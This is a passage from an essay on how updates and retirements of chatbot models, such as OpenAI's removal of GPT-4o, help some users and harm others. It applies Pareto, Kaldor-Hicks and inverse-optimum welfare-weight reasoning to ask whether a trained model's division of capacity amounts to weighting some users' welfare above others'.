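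OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI responded by adding controls for tone, warmth and enthusiasm to later models. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

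Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% of users who selected GPT-4o could be about 100,000 people. The percentage is also an uncertain measure of how many people preferred the model. Free users couldn't select it, so if the percentage includes them, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. Most people also stay with a default, and someone who never changes the setting may have no strong preference.

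Two studies describe what the protesters felt they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Others, including paying customers who felt they had bought access to several models, objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

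Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories, and a post could have up to two reasons. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the commonest were:

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
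| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Wu checked the coding of reasons against a human researcher's on only 200 posts, and agreement was moderate. Both studies also rely on people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's averaged about ten per account. The studies are therefore poor evidence of how many users lost by the change, though they show well what some users valued.

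### Whether empathy declined

Protesters often complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, a reasoning model called o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, then had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The averages for three of the qualities were:

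| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in crisis detection and safe advice were not. Some individual conversations changed much more than the averages, and the newer model, GPT-5-mini, scored as safer for one vulnerable person and riskier for another. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When a user asked for help with panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

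The result doesn't prove the protesters wrong. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with larger models. Keeman and Keeman also used the models outside ChatGPT, with a short instruction to be warm and supportive, which may have hidden a difference in how the models usually respond. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human experts' scores. A person could also miss GPT-4o's humour or rhythm, which an empathy score might not measure.

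Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed warmer because its replies varied more, so users remembered its best replies. The evidence is weak. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and o4-mini's varied even more.

A similar dispute began in November 2026. OpenAI has made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT and plans to retire GPT-5.6 from it on 23 December, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). The new model is better at understanding images, following instructions and searching the web, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026), but Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider the new model inferior. Both views can be right, since a model can improve at all three tasks and still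 suit some people less well.

### Side effects and deliberate changes

It is tempting to treat these protests as evidence of interference. But companies also change their products on purpose, often without altering any parameters. OpenAI lists several such changes:

| Change | When | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| More conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | January 2026 | Instructions given to the model |
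| Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | January and February 2026 | How long the model reasons before it answers |
| Routing of conversations that show acute distress | By October 2025 | Which model answers |
| Smaller model for paying users who reach their limit | March 2026 | Which model answers |
| Better recognition of distress in GPT-5 Instant | October 2025 | The model's training |

In January 2026, OpenAI reduced thinking time for the Standard and Light settings and, by mistake, for the Extended setting too. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. For several weeks, users who relied on long reasoning could have received worse answers even though the model's parameters had not changed.

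Only the last change in the table required new training, and its main effect was intentional. Training can also have side effects. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a scene about grief and, after the update, gets the number of a crisis line. OpenAI wanted the model to respond more readily to distress, but presumably not to fictional distress. If the training examples that helped people in distress also caused this response, the novelist's loss is interference.

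To separate these causes, a developer can first restore the old instructions, thinking time and routing while keeping the new parameters, which shows whether a setting is responsible. If the loss remains, the developer can retrain the model without the examples added for other users. If the loss then disappears, those examples are the likely cause. Chance can also flip answers, so the developer should repeat the training with different random starting values. Retraining a large model this way would be extremely expensive, so developers would probably have to test a smaller one.

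People outside the company can't do most of this, because they see only the answers and several changes often arrive together. GPT-5, for example, was a new model and also introduced a system that switched automatically between fast and slow modes. A user who writes "It feels colder" could be reacting to new parameters, a new instruction or a different model answering under the same name. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to interventions such as routing and safety rules, but a post that blames routing shows only what its writer suspects.

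Complaints also don't measure the gains. If the new model detects a teenager's crisis, the teenager has no reason to know that the old model would have missed it, and people who find an update slightly better rarely say so publicly. A developer who estimated the balance of gains and losses from public reaction would hear mostly from the users who lost.

### Two standards for judging an update

Even with complete data on who gained and who lost, a developer needs a standard for deciding whether the update was worthwhile. Welfare economics offers two that don't require anyone to choose welfare weights openly.

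An update is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The invented update is not one, because the minority's accuracy falls from 80% to 55%. If the old model is already on the Pareto front, no update to a network of the same kind can be a Pareto improvement. A larger network can move the front and make one possible, but the developer still has to choose a version that makes nobody worse off.

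Whether an update harms some users depends heavily on what counts as a loss. Suppose the old version handled 20 of someone's requests well, and each has an independent 5% chance of a negative flip, meaning that the new version handles it badly. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If every lost answer counted, almost every update to a popular service would harm someone. Checking whether each person does worse overall is more reasonable, since one lost answer may matter little to someone who gains five. Averaging over a group is more lenient still and can hide members who lose a lot.

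Keeping the old version available makes the Pareto standard much easier to meet, because users who would lose from the update can decline it. Restoring GPT-4o gave only paying users this option. However, OpenAI explained that retiring old models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use. Users also don't always choose what is best for them. The teenager in Keeman and Keeman's test might have preferred GPT-4o and been less safe with it.

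The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker standard in 1939. An update passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. When a model that treats everyone alike moves from s = 0.2 to s = 0.5, user B's loss falls by 0.39 and user A's rises by 0.21. This is not a Pareto improvement, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if a unit of loss is worth the same amount of money to both users.

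In the example with 100 queries, the majority gains 7.5 correct answers and the minority loses 2.5. The update passes if all correct answers are equally valuable, but fails if a correct answer for the minority is worth more than three times as much as one for the majority. That could easily happen if the minority asks about medicines and the majority about films.

Under this standard, small gains to many users can outweigh much larger losses to a few. Suppose, for illustration, that the retirement of GPT-4o harmed 100,000 people and that each of the other 99.9 million daily users gained one cent a month. The winners could pay each loser up to $9.99 a month, so the retirement would pass if the losers valued GPT-4o at $5 a month and fail if they valued it at $50.

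Measuring that value is difficult. A person with little money might pay at most $5 a month to keep a model but refuse to give it up for less than $50, and the verdict then depends on which figure the economist uses. Any test based on willingness to pay also gives more influence to richer users, who can offer more for the same benefit. And money may not be what people want. In Wu's data, only 1% of the posts that made a demand asked for redress such as financial compensation, while 42% asked for access to GPT-4o.

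Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks standard can reply that a service has many updates, so people who lose from one will gain from others. Suppose each update gives 90% of users a gain of 1 and the other 10% a loss of 3. If the losers are random each time, 10% of users are worse off after one update, about 7% after ten and about 1% after twenty. If the same people lose every time, 10% are worse off after twenty updates, and each of them has lost 60. Those people may also leave and so have less influence on the next version. A developer would have to follow the same groups through several versions and check that the losses fall on different groups before relying on this defence.

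## Whether dividing capacity amounts to weighting people's welfare

The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests let a developer judge an update without openly choosing welfare weights. But a trained model may already contain such weights, whether or not anyone chose them. If most of a network's capacity serves one group, the model seems to treat that group's well-being as more important. Written out, the argument is:

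1. Training minimises a weighted sum of users' losses.
2. If the Pareto front is convex, every point on it minimises such a sum for some set of weights.
3. A user's loss measures how much well-being that user loses, on a scale that is the same for everyone.
4. So the trained model embodies welfare weights.

The weighted sum in step 1 comes from ordinary training, which weights each group by its share of the data. Step 2 is a fact of geometry, and step 3 moves from a claim about losses to a claim about people. "Embodies" in step 4 has several possible meanings, and the argument supports some of them much better than others.

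### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

The best-known reason for adding up people's well-being, instead of following the worst-off rule, is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to justify considering only weighted sums. Suppose that each person ranks prospects (sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities) by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's utilities.

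For example, suppose a coin toss gives user A a utility of 1 and user B nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails. The alternative gives each user 0.5 for certain. Both users expect 0.5 either way, so they are indifferent between the two options, and society must be too. A weighted sum passes this test for any weights. The worst-off rule fails it, because the minimum utility is 0.5 in the certain outcome and zero whichever way the coin lands. The product of the utilities also fails, because it is 0.25 in the certain outcome and zero after either toss.

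Someone who prefers the certain outcome because nobody ends up with nothing will reject the condition about indifference, and therefore the theorem. For those who accept the condition, the theorem shows that overall welfare is a weighted sum of individuals' welfare, but it does not determine the weights. It also describes a planner who can rank every possible prospect, whereas a trained model is a single outcome and does not provide a ranking. Harsanyi's result is therefore a good reason for a developer to think in weighted sums, but it is not evidence that training has already weighted users' welfare.

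### Reading weights from the slope of the front

Economists who study taxation often work backwards from a policy to the weights that would make it the best choice, which they call inverse-optimum weights. The same method works on a Pareto front. If a model minimises a weighted sum, a tiny move along the front can't lower that sum, so the weighted gain to one user must equal the weighted loss to the other. That gives

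w_A/w_B = (fall in B's loss)/(rise in A's loss).

At s = 0.2, a small increase in s lowers B's loss four times as fast as it raises A's. The slope therefore implies weights of 4 to 1 in A's favor, the same ratio as the 0.8 and 0.2 inferred earlier.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, applied this reasoning to US income tax. Making the tax less progressive could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 of benefit to the rich, so the existing tax is the best choice only if a dollar to the poor counts 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. This number can be read as a moral judgement by the people who wrote the tax code, or as an exchange rate for transferring benefits between groups through the tax system. In an earlier draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights*, Hendren (2019) argues that the weights are useful even to someone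 who disagrees with the tax schedule, which makes sense only on the second reading.

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extended the method to any policy that ranks people by a score. Its example is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families and ranked them with a formula based on factors such as occupation, income and housing. A family may rank high because it would benefit a lot, because the policy favours such families, or both. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much different families gained, which they could do because the government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would start early. They then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, given those gains.

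The formula strongly favoured indigenous households, raising their priority by as much as five additional family members would. But these households also gained much more from the money, so a planner who weighted all households equally would have ranked them even higher. The implied welfare weight on them was about 17% lower than on similar non-indigenous families. That figure is fragile, because the weight became slightly higher than on similar families when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms. In both versions, the weight was far smaller than one would infer from the ranking alone.

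A group's share of a network's capacity is like a household's place in the PROGRESA ranking. To infer the weight on the group's welfare from that share, we also need to know how much the group gains from capacity.

### An example with a 90 to 10 split

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training data and group B supplies 10%, and the network divides its capacity between them in the same proportions. The groups are otherwise alike. Each has a loss of C^(−0.3), where C is its share of the capacity, so extra capacity always lowers a group's loss, but by less and less.

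If a little capacity moves from A to B, each group's loss changes at a rate of 0.3 × C^(−1.3). This is about 0.34 for A, which has plenty, and 6.0 for B, which has little. The implied weights are

w_A/w_B = (0.9/0.1)^1.3 ≈ 17.4.

The network behaves as if A's loss counted 17 times as much as B's, although the average training loss weights them only 9 to 1. Other splits of the same network give:

| Capacity of A and B | A's loss | B's loss | Average training loss | Implied weights |
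|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 1.128 | 17 to 1 |
| 84:16 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.122 | 9 to 1 |
| 50:50 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.231 | 1 to 1 |

The middle row shows the split training would reach if it found the minimum. B's loss there is 12% lower than at the 90:10 split, and A's is 2% higher. The mismatch between 17 and 9 therefore means that the example's assumptions can't all hold if training reaches its optimum, not that A gets extra weight beyond the data mix. Training may have stopped early, the losses may have a different shape, or capacity taken from A may help B less than the example assumes.

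The implied weights depend on the shape of the losses. With an exponent of −0.1, a 90:10 split implies weights of 11 to 1, and with −0.5, 27 to 1. If the loss is minus the logarithm of C, the weights are 9 to 1. Real networks may also depart from a proportional split, as the translation models did when they gave tasks with 5% of the weight more than three times that share of capacity.

These weights apply to groups, and converting them into weights on people requires knowing the groups' relative sizes. If A has nine times as many members as B, weights of 9 to 1 count everyone equally, and weights of 17 to 1 count each member of A about 1.9 times as much as each member of B. If the groups are the same size, weights of 17 to 1 count each member of A 17 times as much.

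Even so, the slope is useful regardless of how it arose. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026) show in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions* that comparing the weights a tax schedule implies with the weights society endorses reveals which small reforms would be improvements. Similarly, anyone who thinks A's loss should count less than 17 times as much as B's has a reason to move some of the network's capacity to B.

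### When no weights fit, or too many do

The slope gives a unique answer only if the model is at a smooth point on a convex front. Earlier examples include several models that aren't:

| Position of the model | Weight on A that would make it the best choice |
|---|---|
| Smooth convex front, s = 0.2 | 80% |
| End of the front: two unrelated tasks, one shared unit, all of it serving A | Anything from 50% to 100% |
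| Front of a single point: a user signal and ample capacity | Any weight |
| Dent in the front: losses of 0.6 each, when (0, 1) and (1, 0) are available | None |
| Above the front: losses of 0.16 for A and 0.64 for B | None |

The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice. On the front of A and B, the losses are s² and (1 − s)². Better training could reach the front by cutting A's loss from 0.16 to 0.04 while keeping B's at 0.64, which implies a weight of 80% on A. It could instead cut B's loss from 0.64 to 0.36 while keeping A's at 0.16, which implies a weight of 60% on A. There is no basis in the model for preferring one improvement to the other, so its weights are uncertain even if everything else is known. Zhao and colleagues' distilled reward model did better for both the minority and the majority than ordinary training did, which suggests that real shared models often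 have room for such improvements.

A defender of the argument can treat the gap as noise. Björkegren and colleagues do this for PROGRESA by assuming that the ranking follows the policy's implied values with random errors, then finding the weights that fit best. This works if the errors are unrelated to who people are, but in a neural network they may be related, because the model can take longer to learn what a small group wants.

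Sometimes the fitted weights are evidence of a mistake. Bergstrom and Dodds prove that a negative weight on anyone means the tax schedule is inefficient, since it would be the best choice only for a planner who wanted that person to do badly. Deliberate attempts at fairness can also be inefficient. For one common type of classifier, Hu and Chen prove that tightening a rule that equalises results between groups can leave both groups worse off. When that happens, the sensible conclusion is that the developer has made a mistake, not that the classifier places value on anyone's harm.

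Allowing lotteries between models fills in the dent in the front, as in the earlier example with three tasks. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a set of prospects that includes such lotteries. But most services release one model to everyone, and then no weighted sum describes the choice of the balanced model.

Bergstrom and Dodds avoid part of the problem by looking only for local weights. Under these weights, small changes to the policy gain almost nothing, but the policy may not be the best one available. If the dent is smooth and symmetrical, the local weights at the balanced point are equal, but a planner with equal weights would still switch to one of the lopsided models. Local weights are therefore enough to judge a small reform, but they are a poor guide to what a developer would have chosen from the whole range.

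It is a smaller problem for the argument if many different weights fit. If A's weight could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, we can still rule out the claim that B counted for more than A. When the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, every set of weights selects the same model, but then no user loses out to another, so there is little to dispute.

A harder problem is that finding weights that fit may prove nothing. If each person has a separate weight, as in Hu and Chen's earlier proof, some set of weights will fit even a random allocation. Weights become informative when a few of them have to explain many decisions. Björkegren and colleagues used five characteristics to explain thousands of rankings, so equal weights could have fitted the data but didn't. Bergstrom and Dodds find that when there are many more choices than kinds of people, usually no weights fit, even if negative ones are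 allowed. A convincing test for a chatbot would be whether one weight per group explains how the model divides its quality across hundreds of topics.

### Whether loss measures what people lose

Step 3 has the least support. In the 90:10 example, the figure of 17 to 1 assumes that a unit of loss reduces well-being equally for members of either group. If it reduces well-being twice as much for members of B, the model behaves as if A's well-being counted 35 times as much as B's. If it reduces well-being 17 times as much for members of A, the model weights the two groups' well-being equally. Different assumptions about how loss affects well-being can produce any ratio.

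The loss averages over everything a model writes, so harmless changes of wording and dangerous errors can raise it by the same amount. Even a measure of success on a task can leave out what people gain from succeeding. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Choosing students on that basis may increase the number who pass, but it ignores how much each would benefit from passing.

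People can also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In PROGRESA, the policy implied a higher value on consumption than the families' own decisions did. In a survey of Mexican residents that Björkegren and colleagues ran in 2023, respondents valued improvements in children's health more than they expected parents to. Similar questions arise when a chatbot user enjoys flattery that leads to bad decisions. If the model flatters less, its loss on that user's ratings rises, but the user may be better off. Some critics of welfare economics would drop the scale of well-being. Rosenfeld and Xu cite the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to ask instead what people are able to achieve.

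The inference may still be possible despite these objections, because a company can measure benefits directly, as the PROGRESA study did. It could give randomly chosen members of each group a better model for a month, then compare how much time they save or how many tasks they finish. The results would show how much each group benefits from a given fall in loss. Somebody would still have to decide whether an hour of one person's time is worth as much as an hour of another's, but governments make that kind of decision whenever they set taxes. The conclusion should state that assumption, for example that if an hour saved counts equally for everyone, this model favours A by a certain ratio.

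Research on taxes suggests that even good data may not yield moral principles. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred welfare weights from US taxes between 1979 and 2010 and concluded that drawing moral criteria from them is less straightforward than economists might hope. Tax codes at least result from public debate about who should pay, while few training runs involve a comparable debate about whom the model should serve best.

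### What preference training balances

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer the most direct test of the argument for preference training, because they compare what the training balances with what a welfare optimum requires. They describe a model by its impact instead of its parameters. For each question, take the difference between two possible answers on features such as length and warmth, and call it α. Let p be the probability that the model gives the first answer. The model's impact ψ is the average of

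α × (p − ½)

over all the questions people ask. It records how far the model's choices move people towards each feature, compared with choosing by coin toss. If person n's preferences are a list of weights θ_n on the same features, that person's welfare is θ_n · ψ.

Each person's welfare is a complicated nonlinear function of the model's parameters, but it is linear in the model's impact. The achievable impacts form a convex region with flat sides. For any welfare weights, the best model is the one whose impact lies farthest in the direction of people's weighted average preference.

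Suppose two users, A and B, choose between a short and a long answer to each question. A values the short answer 1 unit more than the long one, while B values the long answer 3 units more. In the standard model of noisy choices, A picks the short answer 73% of the time and B picks it 5% of the time. If each user supplies half the comparisons and the labels are anonymous, the trained model gives the short answer 39% of the time, the average of their two rates.

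Suppose the developer slightly increases the weight on one person's comparisons. More weight on A makes short answers more common, and more weight on B makes them rarer by the same amount. Since B cares three times as much, each unit of extra weight on A lowers average welfare by 0.34 and each unit on B raises it by 0.34, so the two effects cancel.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They treat each person's answer to one question as a source of data. At the end of preference training on pooled comparisons, the sources' marginal effects on welfare average zero. If the weighting maximised welfare, the effect would be zero for every source in use, because otherwise the developer could raise welfare by shifting weight from sources with negative effects to those with positive ones. In the example, B's comparisons have a positive effect, so the training has not found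 the best weighting.

The balance on average isn't evidence that training used any particular set of welfare weights. In the example, the model's rate of short answers is the average of A's and B's rates, so moves towards A's rate and towards B's always cancel, whatever value we put on a short answer. The same is true in the general proof, where the welfare weights affect only a factor that multiplies zero. A model trained this way therefore meets the condition for equal weights, for weights of 100 to 1, and for every other set.

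One could still look for weights that make the 39% model the best choice. The weighted welfare is (w_A − 3w_B)(p − ½), where p is now the probability of a short answer. Unless A's weight is exactly three times B's, this is highest when the model always gives the long answer or always gives the short one. At exactly three times, every value of p is equally good, so the weights give no reason to prefer 39% to 0% or 90%. If the product always outputs the more likely answer, everyone gets long answers, which is optimal for any weight on A up to three times B's. The weights implied by the same parameters therefore depend on a setting that developers can change after training.

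Developers can also weight people's welfare unequally without meaning to. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising total welfare, subject to a minimum level for every person, gives the same result as maximising a sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They calculated the effect using preferences estimated for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under ordinary preference training, some of these people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum removed this harm but lowered average welfare. A developer who set one only to prevent harm might therefore end up giving a few people much more weight than the rest.

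Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their guarantees become approximate if training changes the features themselves or if the features leave out something people care about, and both are likely in a large language model.

### Identical models from different companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release models with identical parameters that answer everyone in the same style, s = 0.2. Alder surveyed its users, decided that short answers matter most to people who use its service in emergencies, and weighted those users 4 to 1 over the others. Birch trained on whatever ratings arrived, and 80% of them came from people who like short answers, because its rating button appeared only in the desktop version, which those people happened to use more.

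A third company, Cedar, ended up with the same model for a different reason. Its data came equally from both groups, but the network learned short answers first, and Cedar stopped training when s had reached 0.2. With more training, s would have risen to 0.5.

The claim that a model embodies welfare weights can be a description, a statement about causes or an accusation, and the three companies differ on each:

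| Claim | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner with weights of 4 to 1 would choose this model | True | True | True |
| Weights of 4 to 1 in training caused the outcome | True | True | False |
| A judgement about people's welfare caused the outcome | True | False | False |
| The company is responsible for the outcome | Yes | Depends on what it could have known and changed | Depends on what it could have known and changed |

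The top row describes the model as if weights existed. This description depends only on the model's behaviour and an assumed scale of well-being, so it applies equally to identical models. Inverse-optimum weights support no stronger claim than this. The description is still useful because users who prefer long answers get the same poor service from all three companies, and they can use the ratio to say how poor it is.

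Claims about causes need evidence from training, which a developer can get by changing the groups' weights, retraining and checking whether the outcome changes in proportion. At Birch, equalising the weights would move s to 0.5. At Cedar they are already equal, and the remedy is to train for longer. Neither experiment would reveal a view about whose welfare matters, because neither company had one. Björkegren and colleagues similarly note that the values implied by a government's policy can differ from the policymaker's own, because the policymaker misjudged who would benefit or because the analyst left out a characteristic that influenced the ranking.

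Responsibility is a separate matter. Birch never decided to favour anyone, but people are often responsible for harm that they didn't intend and could easily have prevented. Birch chose where to put the button, and a simple count of ratings by device might have exposed the problem. It also chose whether to record which ratings came from the same person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer who can weight each person's labels separately can train towards the average preference for any set of welfare weights. If the labels are anonymous and all count equally, the developer can reach at most one outcome. By discarding the record of which ratings came from the same person, Birch gave up the ability to choose, and it can be criticised for that even though it didn't choose the result.

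Conversely, the slope may imply a low weight on B even though the developer did everything reasonable to help, if the network is as large as anyone can afford and B's needs are unusually hard to learn. A model far above the front may have no well-defined weights, but its developer is clearly at fault if it never tested the model on B's requests. A company can therefore be responsible for how well a model serves people whether or not weights can be inferred from the model.

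A company's position can change once it learns whom its model favours. Björkegren and colleagues recommend their method partly as an audit that lets policymakers change a policy if they dislike the values it implies. If Birch runs such an audit, learns that its model favours one group 4 to 1 and releases it again unchanged, it can no longer call the ratio an accident. It may have kept the model because retraining costs too much, not because it thinks the favoured users matter more, but it now has to defend that trade-off to the users who lose by it.
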